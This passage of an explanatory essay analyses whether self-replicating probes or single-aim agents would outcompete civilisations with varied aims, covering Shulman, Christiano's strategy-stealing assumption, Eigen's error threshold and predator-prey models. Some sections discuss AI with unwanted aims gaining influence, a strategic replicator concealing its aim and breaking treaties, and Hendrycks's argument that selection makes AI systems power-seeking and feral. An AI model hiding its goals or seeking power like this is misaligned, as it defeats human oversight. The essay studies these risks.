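By the end of the talk, Carlsmith regretted the word "locust" because it makes the other side sound like vermin. His locusts have to build spaceships and keep getting smarter, since a rival would exploit any stupidity. If consciousness comes with being an intelligent agent that can model itself and the world, a universe of locusts might contain a lot of it. Cooperation might also survive to the extent that it is advantageous, although he doubts that anyone would be kind to the weak.

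Competition in such a universe could keep producing new strategies, as it does in an ecosystem, rather than the single winning design that people often picture repeated everywhere. Carlsmith also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses on land, and A can beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. When contests are circular like this, it isn't obvious that one kind of agent would ever defeat all the others.

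One questioner doubted that locusts must be intelligent, because a superintelligence might find it most efficient to release a mindless blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith conceded that this was possible, but thought a blight would eventually need intelligence if it had to fight clever opponents or solve new problems. He also acknowledged that he had picked his example to be difficult. He chose the value that turns a wasteful strategy into a goal, and real competition might never produce an agent that wants exactly that.

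It might come close, though. Carlsmith thinks there is a gradient, because an agent that starts to value power or growth for its own sake may gain an edge over one that values them only as means. Competition could then produce more and more locust-like agents without anyone setting out to build one. Gómez-Emilsson and Bostrom would recognise this concern as their own, and it makes the case less dependent on a single strange agent.

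### Evolving, strategic and fixed-design replicators

All these arguments apply far more to evolving and strategic replicators than to fixed-design ones. Evolving replicators can take the frontier without having that as a goal, because faster variants keep replacing slower ones, but this takes time and only works if the right variants happen to appear. A strategic replicator can calculate the fastest strategy and adopt it immediately. Hanson suggests that one or two colonists who put winning above everything else would be enough to bring the whole front close to the best possible strategy, given enough generations.

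A fixed-design replicator can't improve, so it would lose its place at the front as soon as anyone found a faster design. It might stay there only if its builders had chosen the best possible design after technology had stopped advancing. Even then, it would need the right strategy for every region it entered. Hanson expects the fastest colonists outside the Galaxy, where useful stopping places are probably much rarer, to stay longer at each stop and travel more slowly so that more of their seeds survive. A machine that kept launching on its old schedule would lose more seeds than it could replace, unless its builders had foreseen the change and included a rule for it.

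## The case that more varied and capable agents would win

The simplest reason to expect more capable agents to win is that a replicator with a fixed design can't improve. Agents with a wider range of aims could also trade and form alliances that a pure replicator can't join, and they could use its methods to expand just as fast. They might also last longer, because a mind that cares only about multiplying could abandon that aim or lose to minds with more varied aims. The strength of each argument depends on whether the replicator has a fixed design, evolves or acts strategically.

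### Meeting something the design did not foresee

A fixed-design replicator has only the responses that its builders gave it. These might include thousands of rules about what to do near a flaring star or in a system without metals. But an intelligent opponent, unlike a natural hazard, can search for situations the rules don't cover. It can capture one machine, experiment until it finds an attack that works, and use the same attack on every other copy. The machines can't develop a defence unless their builders are still around to issue a new design.

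Searching for a weakness takes time, which the replicators' opponent may not have. If the search lasted fifty years, Matloff's star probes would complete a ten-thousandth of one doubling, but Drexler's molecular machines, doubling every 17 minutes, would use up everything within reach in the first few days.

The ability to respond to anything also has a disadvantage. The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* summarises an argument by the blogger Beren that a specialist needn't learn about features of the world that don't affect its task, and can exploit patterns that recur in it. Beren connects this with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that a method that beats the average on some problems must do worse on others. A narrow machine may therefore outgrow a clever one in an unchanging environment. It loses that advantage if the environment changes, which an opponent may cause on purpose.

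Evolving replicators are harder to judge. A commenter on a 2026 essay discussed below pointed to ants, which are hugely successful because they are well adapted to their surroundings. If tiny agents could copy themselves using almost no resources, and take useful mechanisms from competitors more reliably than DNA allows, vast numbers of simple, fast-mutating agents might beat a few very clever ones. The essay's author replied that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Who is right depends on the length of a generation. Selection works only through which variants survive, so replicators that breed every hour might keep up with a laboratory, while probes that wait 500,000 years between generations would not.

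Against a strategic replicator, the argument from inflexibility fails completely, because it has laboratories too.

### Trade and alliances

Agents that want different things can both gain from trade. Carlsmith, answering a question after his talk, described a market in which a mind that maximises staples trades very profitably with one that maximises paperclips, although neither cares about anything that people value. Distance would limit trade in goods between stars, because matter sent back using little energy would spend millions of years on slow orbits. But information travels at the speed of light, so allies could share engine designs or ways to disable a replicator.

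A pure replicator would try to take every star system for its copies, so everyone who holds a system has a reason to oppose it, even if they disagree about other things. It may also have trouble finding backers, because launching the first interstellar seeds would take an enormous effort, and it is easier to raise support for probes that will eventually build something people value.

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) argues that advanced civilisations might get on with one another because extra material resources bring less and less benefit. They therefore lose little by sharing and can gain from it later. He imagines equally skilled foragers whose luck varies. One with a huge haul gives away food she could hardly have used, and the person she saves feeds her when her own luck turns. Another forager keeps everything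 and lets her neighbour starve, and she later starves too.

As evidence, Vallstrom cites findings that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, and that wealthy countries gain little well-being from using more resources. He also cites bargaining experiments in which one player offers another a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Players refused unfair offers less often when the sum was larger, but proposers also offered a smaller share of it. In other studies, people lied more readily when more money was at stake. So the evidence that wealth makes people cooperative is mixed, and it all comes from humans.

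His simulations have two rounds. Players first divide a sum that brings diminishing returns. The program then pairs the most cooperative players with the best of the less cooperative half for another division. Offers settle around half, or higher if good partners add to the proposer's gains. The pairing rule rewards cooperative players with better partners, so it is not very surprising that cooperation evolves.

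A more serious problem is that the argument doesn't apply to pure replicators. If benefits are logarithmic, going from one star system to two is worth as much as going from a thousand to two thousand, so a civilisation with a thousand has little reason to fight for more. But a pure replicator values each additional copy equally, so a thousand more systems are worth a thousand times as much to it as one more. Vallstrom may have explained why many civilisations would choose not to fill their galaxies, but that doesn't mean they would defeat one that did.

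A strategic replicator would also trade whenever trade led to more copies. It could sell engine designs, respect a border for a million years and join an alliance against a cruder rival. Its difficulty would be credibility. Anyone who knew its aim would expect it to break a treaty once conquest paid better, and might combine with others against it while it was still weak. But it could hide its aim, and civilisations with many aims have reasons to break treaties too. (Two strategic replicators would be natural allies only if each counted the other's copies as its own.)

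Alliances therefore work best against machines that can't bargain. A fixed-design replicator can't accept a border unless its builders gave it a rule for doing so. Evolving replicators might develop useful relationships with other organisms, as many living things have, but they can't promise to maintain them.

### Postponing everything except expansion

In 2012 Carl Shulman replied to Hanson's model by imagining a contest between two civilisations that begin to expand from neighbouring stars at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians, named after the Greek word for flourishing, want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast, because they could put off everything else until their probes had reached the most distant galaxies available.

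Shulman estimated how much the extra aim would slow the Eudaimonians. A probe already has to carry an artificial intelligence to guide it, star charts and a store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to build a good society one day, or simply to obey orders that arrive later, might add one part in a billion to the data. The data would be a small part of a probe that also needs engines, fuel, shielding and a factory, so Shulman suggested that the aim might slow the expansion by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and random differences in the distances between stars would affect their progress far more.

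If the Eudaimonians spread a trillionth more slowly than the Locusts, they would not fall far enough behind to be surrounded. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch them, so only those within some billions of light years are reachable. In an infinite universe without this limit, the Locusts would eventually surround the Eudaimonians, who would be a trillion light years behind after a trillion trillion light years.

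Shulman made a similar argument about burning resources for speed. Early in the race, using up one star system might win several others, and the Eudaimonians would do it too. As the reachable universe filled, using up a system would gain less, and they would stop well before burning the last ones.

The trillionth is a guess, and it applies only to aims that can wait, such as a plan to build concert halls in ten billion years, which a probe can carry as data. A commitment to keep living people safe during the voyage can't wait, and a refusal to use suffering minds as pilots affects the design of every probe. One reader of Shulman's essay accepted the strategy but thought it required a great deal of foresight and self-control. That patience might be easier to build into a probe than to find in a person, but it would have to survive every generation of copying. Another reader objected that if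 attackers could easily take a settled system, its owners might put all their resources into defence and never create the happy lives.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI researcher Paul Christiano later generalised this kind of reasoning to people and AI systems. His strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy an AI with unwanted aims could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the group can decide later what to do with it. Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with a utilitarian who competes with a paperclip maximiser by doing everything the maximiser does until the end, and only then making something other than paperclips.

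If the assumption held exactly, everyone's share of power would tend to stay the same. Suppose the AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and an equally good strategy. By symmetry, every group should expect to end up with as much as the AI, so humans would keep 99%. A civilisation that started with most of the resources could therefore expect to keep its share against a replicator, but one that started with little couldn't expect to catch up.

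The name comes from the theory of board games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead. The proof is about which strategies exist, so it doesn't require anyone to wait and imitate an opponent's moves. One critic gave the example of a gunfighter who is shot while waiting to copy his opponent, but a gunfighter who planned ahead could have shot first. The critic was right to worry, though, that a hidden minority with 1% of the resources might destroy everyone else before they knew they had an enemy.

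Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considered the most important to be that people might learn to build clever AI without learning to give it the aims they want. Several others apply to replicators:

- Suppose 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another. The minority threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority can't copy the threat, because it has much more to lose.
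- An AI that starts with 1% and spends all of it on the future could end up with about a tenth of the influence if people spend only a tenth of their resources that way. The majority might recover some of this by taxing savers.
- Agents with simple aims may find it easier to agree on a joint plan, while people with complicated aims need institutions they can trust.
- If an AI's aim is to do whatever a certain person wants, a rival can attack it by manipulating that person.

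Recklessness can also defeat strategy-stealing, as a small game shows. A civilisation values its own victory at 3, its rival's victory at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. The rival values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A button gives whoever presses it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. The civilisation moves first and can press, pass or surrender. If it passes, the rival has the same choice. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

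The rival would press, since 60% of 3 is 1.8 and half of 3 is only 1.5. The civilisation can foresee this, so passing is worth 60% of 2 to it, or 1.2. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering 2, so it surrenders. The rival wins without pressing the button, because it cares less about ruin.

If the rival is a pure replicator, however, the civilisation may consider its victory worthless. The civilisation's payoff from losing is then 0 instead of 2, and it presses. In this game, recklessness works only against an opponent that would much rather lose than risk destroying everything. People who think a universe full of copies is no better than an empty one may not feel that way, though they might still hesitate if others would die as well. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised the extreme case of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the physical state of space. If it were possible to trigger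 one, an agent with very few resources could destroy everything unless someone policed all of space to prevent it.

Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to serve as a default. He added that a majority often doesn't need to copy a dangerous minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority instead. The default seems safe for fixed-design replicators, because they have one strategy and anyone can study it. Evolving replicators keep producing new methods but can't prevent others from copying them. A strategic replicator, however, can look for methods that its rivals understand but refuse to use.

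### Whether a crude aim would last

The discussion so far has assumed that a strategic replicator will keep wanting copies. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the usual reason for thinking it could, which is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form of the thesis adds that making such an agent involves no extra difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. For example, if aliens reliably paid a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them.

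In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace accepts that a mind could have making paperclips as its final aim, but doubts that such a mind would win. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, so a mind that came to understand the world through entirely new physics would have to keep translating it into new terms. The mind would also have to reject changes to itself that made its motives more adaptable, and keep paperclips as its final aim after learning that the aim was an accident of training. All this takes effort that a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake could spend on becoming more intelligent. Lumpenspace therefore expects competition to favour minds that seek more intelligence, but does not expect them to be kind to people.

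The essay's main example is human beings. Evolution gave people drives to explore the next valley and win status, and those drives now lead them to build rockets and study abstract mathematics. This is some evidence that aims broaden as intelligence grows, but it comes from one species, and people have also kept narrower evolved drives, such as a taste for sugar.

Critics replied that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds could be designed, and that nobody thinks competition makes every goal equally likely. One said the essay attacked a position few people hold. Others thought a single agent might defeat everyone before competition could change its goal. lumpenspace answered that a sole ruler would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee, and that even the inventive British Empire eventually broke up. But a commenter suspected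 that staying in sole control might not be so hard, since the largest organised powers have held a growing share of Earth's resources.

Like Shulman's Eudaimonians, a paperclip maximiser could pursue intelligence for billions of years as a means, and start making paperclips only at the end. If a good civilisation loses almost nothing by postponing its goals, a foolish machine should lose almost nothing either. lumpenspace thinks motives in which intelligence is only a tool are less likely to survive repeated self-improvement, and says the argument would be wrong if agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lost to narrow, rigid ones in complex environments.

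Even if lumpenspace is right about paperclips, the argument is much weaker against replicators, because selection rewards their goal of self-propagation. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares any other goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which a skilful person can keep upright for a long time until a puff of wind tips it over for good. On this view, other goals eventually give way to self-propagation, so a civilisation would have to protect its love of music constantly.

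An agent that wants to copy itself must decide what counts as a copy. If it accepts only exact duplicates, it can't improve its design, however clever it is. If it also accepts improved versions, its descendants may eventually want something else. An agent that accepted any powerful successor wouldn't need to check its successors, but it would become harder to call them the same replicator. Fixed-design and evolving replicators don't face this problem because they have no aim to reflect on.

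### One aim, many methods

The main objection to the case for varied agents is that a single final aim doesn't require narrow methods. A strategic replicator could employ physicists and diplomats. It could design some descendants for hot systems and others for cold ones, keep rival schools of engineering in case one was mistaken, and support research with no obvious use because some of it would turn out to be useful. It would look as varied as any civilisation, even though its only final aim was to make more copies of itself.

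One forum essay argues that distance would lead even a paperclip maximiser to fill space with diverse minds. New threats could appear anywhere, and news of them would reach a headquarters thousands of light years away too late, so each region would need its own intelligence. Financial firms put their computers next to the exchanges for a similar reason. A mind suited to local conditions would also need fewer resources than one prepared for everything, so even minds that started out identical would grow different in different regions.

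Readers of that essay pointed out that all these minds would still serve the goal of making paperclips. They might have no experiences, or be in constant torment if that made the paperclips more secure. The original agent would also have to keep them loyal. These objections affect whether such a universe would be worth having, but they don't remove the competitive advantage of local intelligence.

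It is hard to say how much varied aims still help in themselves. Trade depends on partners wanting different things, but a single-minded agent can trade with outsiders. People who love obscure subjects sometimes discover things that no planner would have paid for. A replicator that understood this could create such minds, although it might cut off their resources too early if it judged them by how many copies of itself their work produced. Different aims also cause quarrels, which a single-minded agent with loyal descendants would avoid.

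The argument from variety is strong against a fixed-design replicator, which has neither kind of variety. An evolving replicator gets new methods only as mutations produce them. A strategic replicator can have whatever methods are useful to it, so the outcome depends on how much a civilisation is slowed down by its other aims.

### What a handicap costs

A replicator of 1,000 tonnes needs about 117 doublings to match the mass of all the Galaxy's stars. Suppose a civilisation starts at the same time with the same mass, but its growth rate is lower by a fraction h. While the replicator doubles 117 times, the civilisation doubles 117(1 − h) times, so it ends up behind by a factor of

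2^(117h)

The table compares this with the loss when two agents expand into separate regions of space and h is the reduction in the speed of their frontiers.

| Handicap | Factor behind after 117 doublings | Volume lost at a steady frontier speed |
|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | 1 (to nine decimal places) | 3 trillionths |
| 1% | 2.3 | 3% |
| 10% | 3,300 | 27% |
| 50% | 4 × 10^17 | 88% |

With a 1% handicap, the civilisation would still have about 31% of the combined mass of itself and the replicators, but with a 10% handicap it would have only about 0.03%. The gap would be smaller if growth stopped sooner. Turning the mass of the asteroid belt into machines would take only about 51 doublings, after which a 10% handicap would leave the civilisation behind by a factor of about 34.

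Exponential growth lasts only while there is unused material nearby. Vallstrom notes that it can't continue through space, because every copy takes up room and later ones have to travel further to find any. If settlements lay along a line, on average only one of each settlement's offspring would find somewhere new, however many it launched. In three dimensions, the number of settlements can grow no faster than the cube of time. A slower agent's disadvantage then stops compounding, and one that expands 10% more slowly holds 27% less volume however long the expansion lasts. This assumes each agent has its own region. If they started from the same place, the faster one could still take nearly everything, as Carlsmith's locusts would.

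Aims that can wait, like those of Shulman's Eudaimonians, belong in the top row. Spending half of a civilisation's output on the present while its rival reinvests everything belongs in the bottom row for as long as growth remains exponential. Safety checks, protecting living people and refusing to be cruel probably fall somewhere in between, but nobody knows where.

A fixed-design replicator would have a handicap too if research raised the civilisation's growth rate and the replicator couldn't match it. By the same formula, a difference of a few per cent would be enough to decide the contest. Against a strategic replicator, which would also do the research, a civilisation loses almost nothing if it can postpone what it cares about. If it can't, it needs some other advantage at least as large as its own handicap.

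## Whether the copies would stay the same

A third view is that a universe of identical copies could never last, because no machine copies perfectly. Most of the arguments so far rest on the opposite assumption, that a replicator keeps its design unless someone improves it. Von Neumann recognised that offspring inherit errors in the design description. Over enough generations, these errors might ruin the machines, or turn them into different kinds that compete and feed on one another, forming an ecology. The outcome depends on copy fidelity, which is how exactly the description is copied, and on how well each machine builds what the description specifies.

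### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much information a population of replicators can keep when its copying is imperfect. Suppose a description has ν symbols and the copier gets each one wrong with probability μ. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − μ)^ν, which is close to e^(−μν) when μ is small. Suppose also that the original design leaves s times as many offspring as any of its mutants. It can hold its place among them only if

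s × e^(−μν) > 1, which means μν < ln s

The product μν is the average number of errors per copy. A design twice as prolific as its mutants can tolerate about 0.7 errors per copy, and one a thousand times as prolific can tolerate only about seven.

Eigen was thinking of the first self-copying molecules, for which this limit looked severe. At an error rate of 1%, selection can maintain a sequence of only about 100 symbols, according to *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*. More accurate copying seems to need proteins, but a sequence that codes for proteins must be longer than this. *Hypercycle* calls this circular problem Eigen's paradox. Engineers could avoid it by building all the error-correcting equipment into the first replicator.

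Biologists call the loss of the original design beyond this threshold an error catastrophe, but the population may survive it. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains why using just two types. In one example, the original has three offspring and its mutant has two, but the original's copies go wrong twice as often. When half of the original's copies and a quarter of the mutant's go wrong, each type leaves 1.5 offspring like itself. At any higher error rate the original disappears, while the mutant lasts until half of its own copies go wrong. In the same way, a swarm could lose its builders' design and go on multiplying with a slower one that tolerates errors better.

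Eigen's threshold also requires that defective copies can reproduce. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, cites a proof that the threshold exists only if no mutation is lethal. Dead mutants can't crowd out the original, so a few perfect copies always remain. (This assumes an unlimited population that stays the same size. A real one could still die out if too few of its copies worked.)

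This matters for machines because von Neumann expected most errors in the copying equipment to end the lineage. A blog essay, *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), applies Eigen's formula to a probe with 10,000 components and 100 specifications for each. With s set at 2, fewer than one specification in a million can go wrong per generation. The essay justifies this value on the grounds that a faulty probe has no offspring, but s would then be infinite and Eigen's threshold wouldn't apply. The error limit still works as a limit for extinction. If every probe builds two others and any error is fatal, the average number of working offspring is 2 × e^(−μν), which falls below one at the same error rate.

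### Faults in the parts

A machine can follow a perfect description and still build a bad copy. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) argued that manufacturing faults could stop probes from spreading far even if no bit in their computers ever changed. He took the idea from living cells. Ribosomes build the cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes, so a slightly inaccurate ribosome may build worse ones. Models from the 1970s showed that below a critical accuracy, every generation is worse than the last until the cell can't make proteins at all. Above that accuracy, where living cells normally stay, the error rate settles at a steady level.

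Kowald illustrated the bad outcome with a toy model. A probe loses 5% of its function with every copying, so after n generations its function is

S = 0.95^n

The time it needs to build a copy, in years, is

T = 425 / (S − 0.1)

The first copy takes 500 years. As S falls towards 0.1, the time needed for each copy grows without limit, and copying stops altogether at the 45th generation. Kowald assumed that the stars were five light years apart and that the probes flew at 1% of the speed of light. Under these assumptions, the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never get beyond 225 light years.

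The model assumes a constant percentage loss, and any such loss would eventually stop the probes, so the collapse is built in. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid it, but argues that nobody would want to, because strict inspection takes time and extra machinery, and designers with limited lifespans would rather see results soon. Even without errors, probes would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, while Kowald guesses that intelligent beings live a few thousand years at most. He therefore expects every civilisation to choose a probe that copies itself quickly but slightly inaccurately, and whose copies eventually stop working.

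That prediction is reasonable for explorers, but much less so for the replicators people fear. Someone who wanted permanent expansion would put up with the inspections, and a strategic replicator that doesn't age has no reason to be as impatient as its designers. Selection would also favour accuracy. Any lineages that carried instructions for stricter inspection would fall behind at first, but in Kowald's model only their probes would ever get further than 225 light years from home.

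Engineers also have ways to keep faults from building up. As *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* explains, a machine whose gauge reads 1% high will pass on the error if it uses that gauge to set its offspring's. The essay proposes calibrating each new machine against something that doesn't drift, such as the light a particular atom emits or the spacing of atoms in a crystal. Faults then recur without compounding. If every generation fell 5% short of the blueprint, rather than 5% short of its parent, the 45th would still have 95% of its intended function instead of 10%. The essay also describes a 1997 proposal by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle for building small parts into larger ones in stages, with machines testing them at every stage. A process like this can tolerate a failure rate of 0.1% or more if it replaces the bad modules before the next stage.

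### Copying a trillion bits

The description is easier to protect than the parts, because a machine can compare two strings of bits exactly. Suppose the description is 10^12 bits long and the copier gets one bit in a billion wrong. Each new machine then starts with about 1,000 errors, far more than Eigen's formula allows if they all matter.

Now suppose each machine stores three copies of the description and takes the majority value for each bit. A bit is read wrongly only if at least two copies have an error there. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about 3 × (10^-9)^2, or 3 × 10^-18 per bit. Over the whole description, that is 3 × 10^-6 errors, or one wrong bit in every 330,000 machines. The machine can then write three fresh copies from the majority values for its offspring, so errors in single copies don't build up from one generation to the next.

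With eleven stored copies, at least six must be wrong at the same bit. There are 462 ways to choose six copies out of eleven, so the expected number of errors per machine is

10^12 × 462 × (10^-9)^6 ≈ 5 × 10^-40

The table gives the expected number of wrong bits for one machine, for one probe at each of 10^11 stars, and for 10^35 machines. About 10^35 thousand-tonne machines would weigh as much as the Galaxy's stars.

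| Copies stored | One machine | 10^11 probes | 10^35 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10^14 | 10^38 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^-6 | 300,000 | 3 × 10^29 |
| 5 | 10^-14 | 0.001 | 10^21 |
| 9 | 10^-31 | 10^-20 | 13,000 |
| 11 | 5 × 10^-40 | 5 × 10^-29 | 0.00005 |

Eleven copies would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which is very little data for a machine that carries a factory. If the calculation is right, a replicator with a fixed design could convert the whole Galaxy with little chance of a single wrong bit anywhere.

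The calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent, and this could fail in several ways. The equipment that counts the votes can itself break down. Von Neumann took up this problem in a 1956 paper on building reliable machines from unreliable parts, and his answer was to make the voters redundant too. If each layer of voting turns an error rate ε into cε², where c is a constant, then after k layers the rate is

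(cε)^(2^k) / c

With c = 3 and ε = 1%, three layers reduce the rate to about 2 × 10^-13. But if ε is more than a third, each layer increases the rate. Real voting circuits can also perform worse than they should in theory. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* reports a 2005 analysis of triplicated circuits on reprogrammable chips, in which up to 13% of radiation faults could get past the protection because radiation had corrupted the memory that defined the circuits.

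A burst of radiation, or a bug in the voting software that every machine has inherited, could also damage every copy at once. If one copying in 10^30 suffered a fault that changed all eleven copies in the same way, 10^35 machines would include about 100,000 mutants, and storing more copies wouldn't help. Any shared fault more common than about one in 10^35 copyings therefore matters more than all the independent errors together.

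Voting also does not prevent deliberate changes. A strategic replicator that improved its engine would write the new design into all eleven copies, and voting would then preserve it as faithfully as the original. An opponent who got access to the copies could also rewrite all eleven.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, gives another reason to expect few dangerous mutants. Frank Tipler suggested that designers could make any mutated probe stillborn, and Wiley proposes doing this with a checksum, a number computed from the probe's description that no longer matches if the description changes. He also compares probes with the human body, which makes about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, often without a single cancer. Exploring the Galaxy would take only about 10^11 copies, so the risk should be about 100,000 times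 smaller than one person's risk of cancer, even if probes were engineered no better than a body.

Wiley's comparison works for explorers that leave one probe at each star. But replicators that turned the stars into 10^35 machines would make as many copies as there are cell divisions in 10^19 human lifetimes. If their error rate were close to the body's, they would produce an enormous number of cancers.

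### If mutants preyed on the rest

Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that some mutant probes would become predators. A finished probe contains refined metal and working parts, so taking one apart may be easier than mining an asteroid. As Wiley describes their argument, the mutants would stop exploring and hunt other probes, and a food web might develop in part of the Galaxy and slow or stop the expansion.

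Biologists often model predators and prey with the Lotka-Volterra equations. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Without predators, the prey multiply at a rate α. Predators kill them at a rate βxy, because the number of encounters depends on both the number of prey, x, and the number of predators, y. The predators gain δxy from eating prey and die at a rate γ. When prey are plentiful, the predators multiply until they have eaten so many prey that they begin to starve. The prey then recover and the cycle starts again. In these basic equations, neither population ever quite dies out.

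The equations treat predators and prey as living in one place, but probes would be spread over thousands of light years and moving outwards. Wiley argues that predators could never catch them all. A probe is hard to catch between the stars, so predators have to attack where the prey stop to build copies. The predators must also stop to reproduce, so they don't catch up. If a predator appears on the eastern side of an expanding disc of probes, the western edge keeps moving away from it. Wiley allows that predators could block the stars beyond them and leave a "predator shadow" of unvisited systems. If enough predators arose through separate mutations around the edge, they could enclose the whole expansion. And because the Galaxy is finite, perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey.

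Wiley's argument depends on predators being no faster than their prey, which is doubtful if they build themselves from ready-made parts. Suppose both kinds take 500 years to fly five light years, but the prey then need 500 years to build copies and the predators need only 100. The prey advance at 0.5% of the speed of light and the predators at 0.83%. If a predator appears at the edge of a region 1,000 light years in radius, its descendants can reach the front on the opposite side after 600,000 years. By then the front is only 4,000 light years from home, well inside the Galaxy. (The figures are invented, and the predators would also have to find enough prey along the way.)

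Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, applied the equations to a network of stars. He simulated 500 stars in a ring around the Galaxy's centre, linked each to its near neighbours, and gave each its own populations of predator and prey probes. Probes moved between neighbouring stars after a delay. Each system had a carrying capacity K for prey, so their growth term became αx(1 − x/K).

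When all the stars had the same properties, the populations rose and fell, then settled. With very little travel between stars, settling took 200 to 400 million years. When the prey multiplied faster at some stars than others, the total kept oscillating, with a main period of nearly nine million years. Prey survived in large numbers throughout and sometimes outnumbered the predators, though they could still be well below what the resources would support. With the values Forgan used for a single star, a system with room for 20,000 prey settles at about 1,000, along with about 430 predators.

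In Forgan's model predators eat only other probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think this unlikely. A mutation that stopped a probe from recognising its relatives would not usually destroy its ability to mine, so the mutant could live on asteroids as well. Their equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The new term Ay is the predators' growth from raw materials, and Bx is the rate at which prey mutate into predators. If A is greater than γ, the predators multiply even without prey. The prey decline whenever y is above (α − B)/β, and once the predators pass that level they never fall back below it. The original probes die out, and the mutants then multiply about as fast as the originals would have if there had been no mutants. The result is the same if only one mutation ever happens.

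Prey persist in the basic equations and in Forgan's simulations, but not if predators can also mine. Chen and colleagues seem right about mining, but their model ignores distance, so a predator can threaten prey across the Galaxy as easily as prey nearby. If distance were included, some of the originals might still survive near a fast-moving front. Predators don't eliminate replicators in either model. The original design may give way to a mixture of kinds, or to one successor after another, but self-copying machines continue to fill the available systems, so a civilisation in their path would gain little from the change.

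Chen and colleagues advise anyone who wants the expansion to continue to keep a probe's foraging separate from its ability to recognise its own kind. Making a probe stop foraging when it loses that ability might seem sensible, but it makes one mutation more likely to damage both functions and produce a predator that can live only on other probes. The population might then cycle or settle instead of growing exponentially. Someone who wanted to limit the damage from a runaway might prefer to link the functions, although relying on a mutation that may never happen would be a gamble.

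### Whether selection governs designed machines

In these models, variation is accidental, but intelligent machines could plan what their successors will be like. In a 2023 paper, the researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would shape AI systems anyway. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. He argued that AI systems developed in competition with one another would meet all three, and that selection would tend to make them selfish and eager for power, as it has with most living things.

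Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the three conditions are too weak to support that conclusion. Dog breeding meets them too, but it has produced many docile and obedient animals because people decide which dogs have puppies. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. It is most Darwinian when faithful copying leaves room for small random changes and nobody directs the result, and less so when designers make large deliberate changes or lineages freely borrow from one another. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply without mutating.

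Boudry and Friederich judge whether something is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which escaped this control and competed to copy themselves could be very dangerous, and they call such systems "feral". By that test, a von Neumann probe is feral as soon as it leaves its makers, because nobody decides whether it makes another copy. But they add that natural selection also needs a source of variation. A feral machine with eleven well-protected copies of its description might have almost no variation, in which case it would multiply unchanged.

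Strategic replicators are the difficult case. Boudry and Friederich think intelligent machines might direct their own evolution, so that foresight rather than blind selection would determine what survives. A single replicator could do this if it had complete control over its descendants. But if several groups made different plans and none controlled the others, frontier selection would still apply, however carefully each group designed its successors. Hendrycks's argument is therefore stronger for rival planners spread across space than for products whose makers can withdraw them.

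### What would settle the question

Engineers can't yet test how accurately a replicator would manufacture its copies, because they have no replicator to test. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) asks whether anyone has worked out the full process for turning asteroid material into finished machine parts without supplies from Earth, even for iron alone, and whether any material could survive 10,000 years or more in transit. It suggests that ageing and the difficulty of making every part would stop the machines before their software did.

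Researchers have already measured copying accuracy at the molecular scale. According to *The Error Correction Recursion Problem*, in 2012 they made crystals of DNA tiles that copied each bit of a pattern with 99.98% accuracy, and 78% of the four-bit patterns were correct after two generations. In a similar experiment with factories, each would build the next from raw materials while engineers measured whether the faults compounded or levelled off. This might not take many generations, because at Kowald's 5% loss the tenth factory would have only about 60% of the first one's function, whereas with good calibration it would be about as accurate as the second.

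Rare faults in the description are much harder to rule out. An experimenter can flip individual bits and confirm that the voting corrects them, but no test could show that a fault shared by all the copies happens less than once in 10^35 copyings. Anyone relying on that figure would have to trust that the designers had listed everything that could go wrong.

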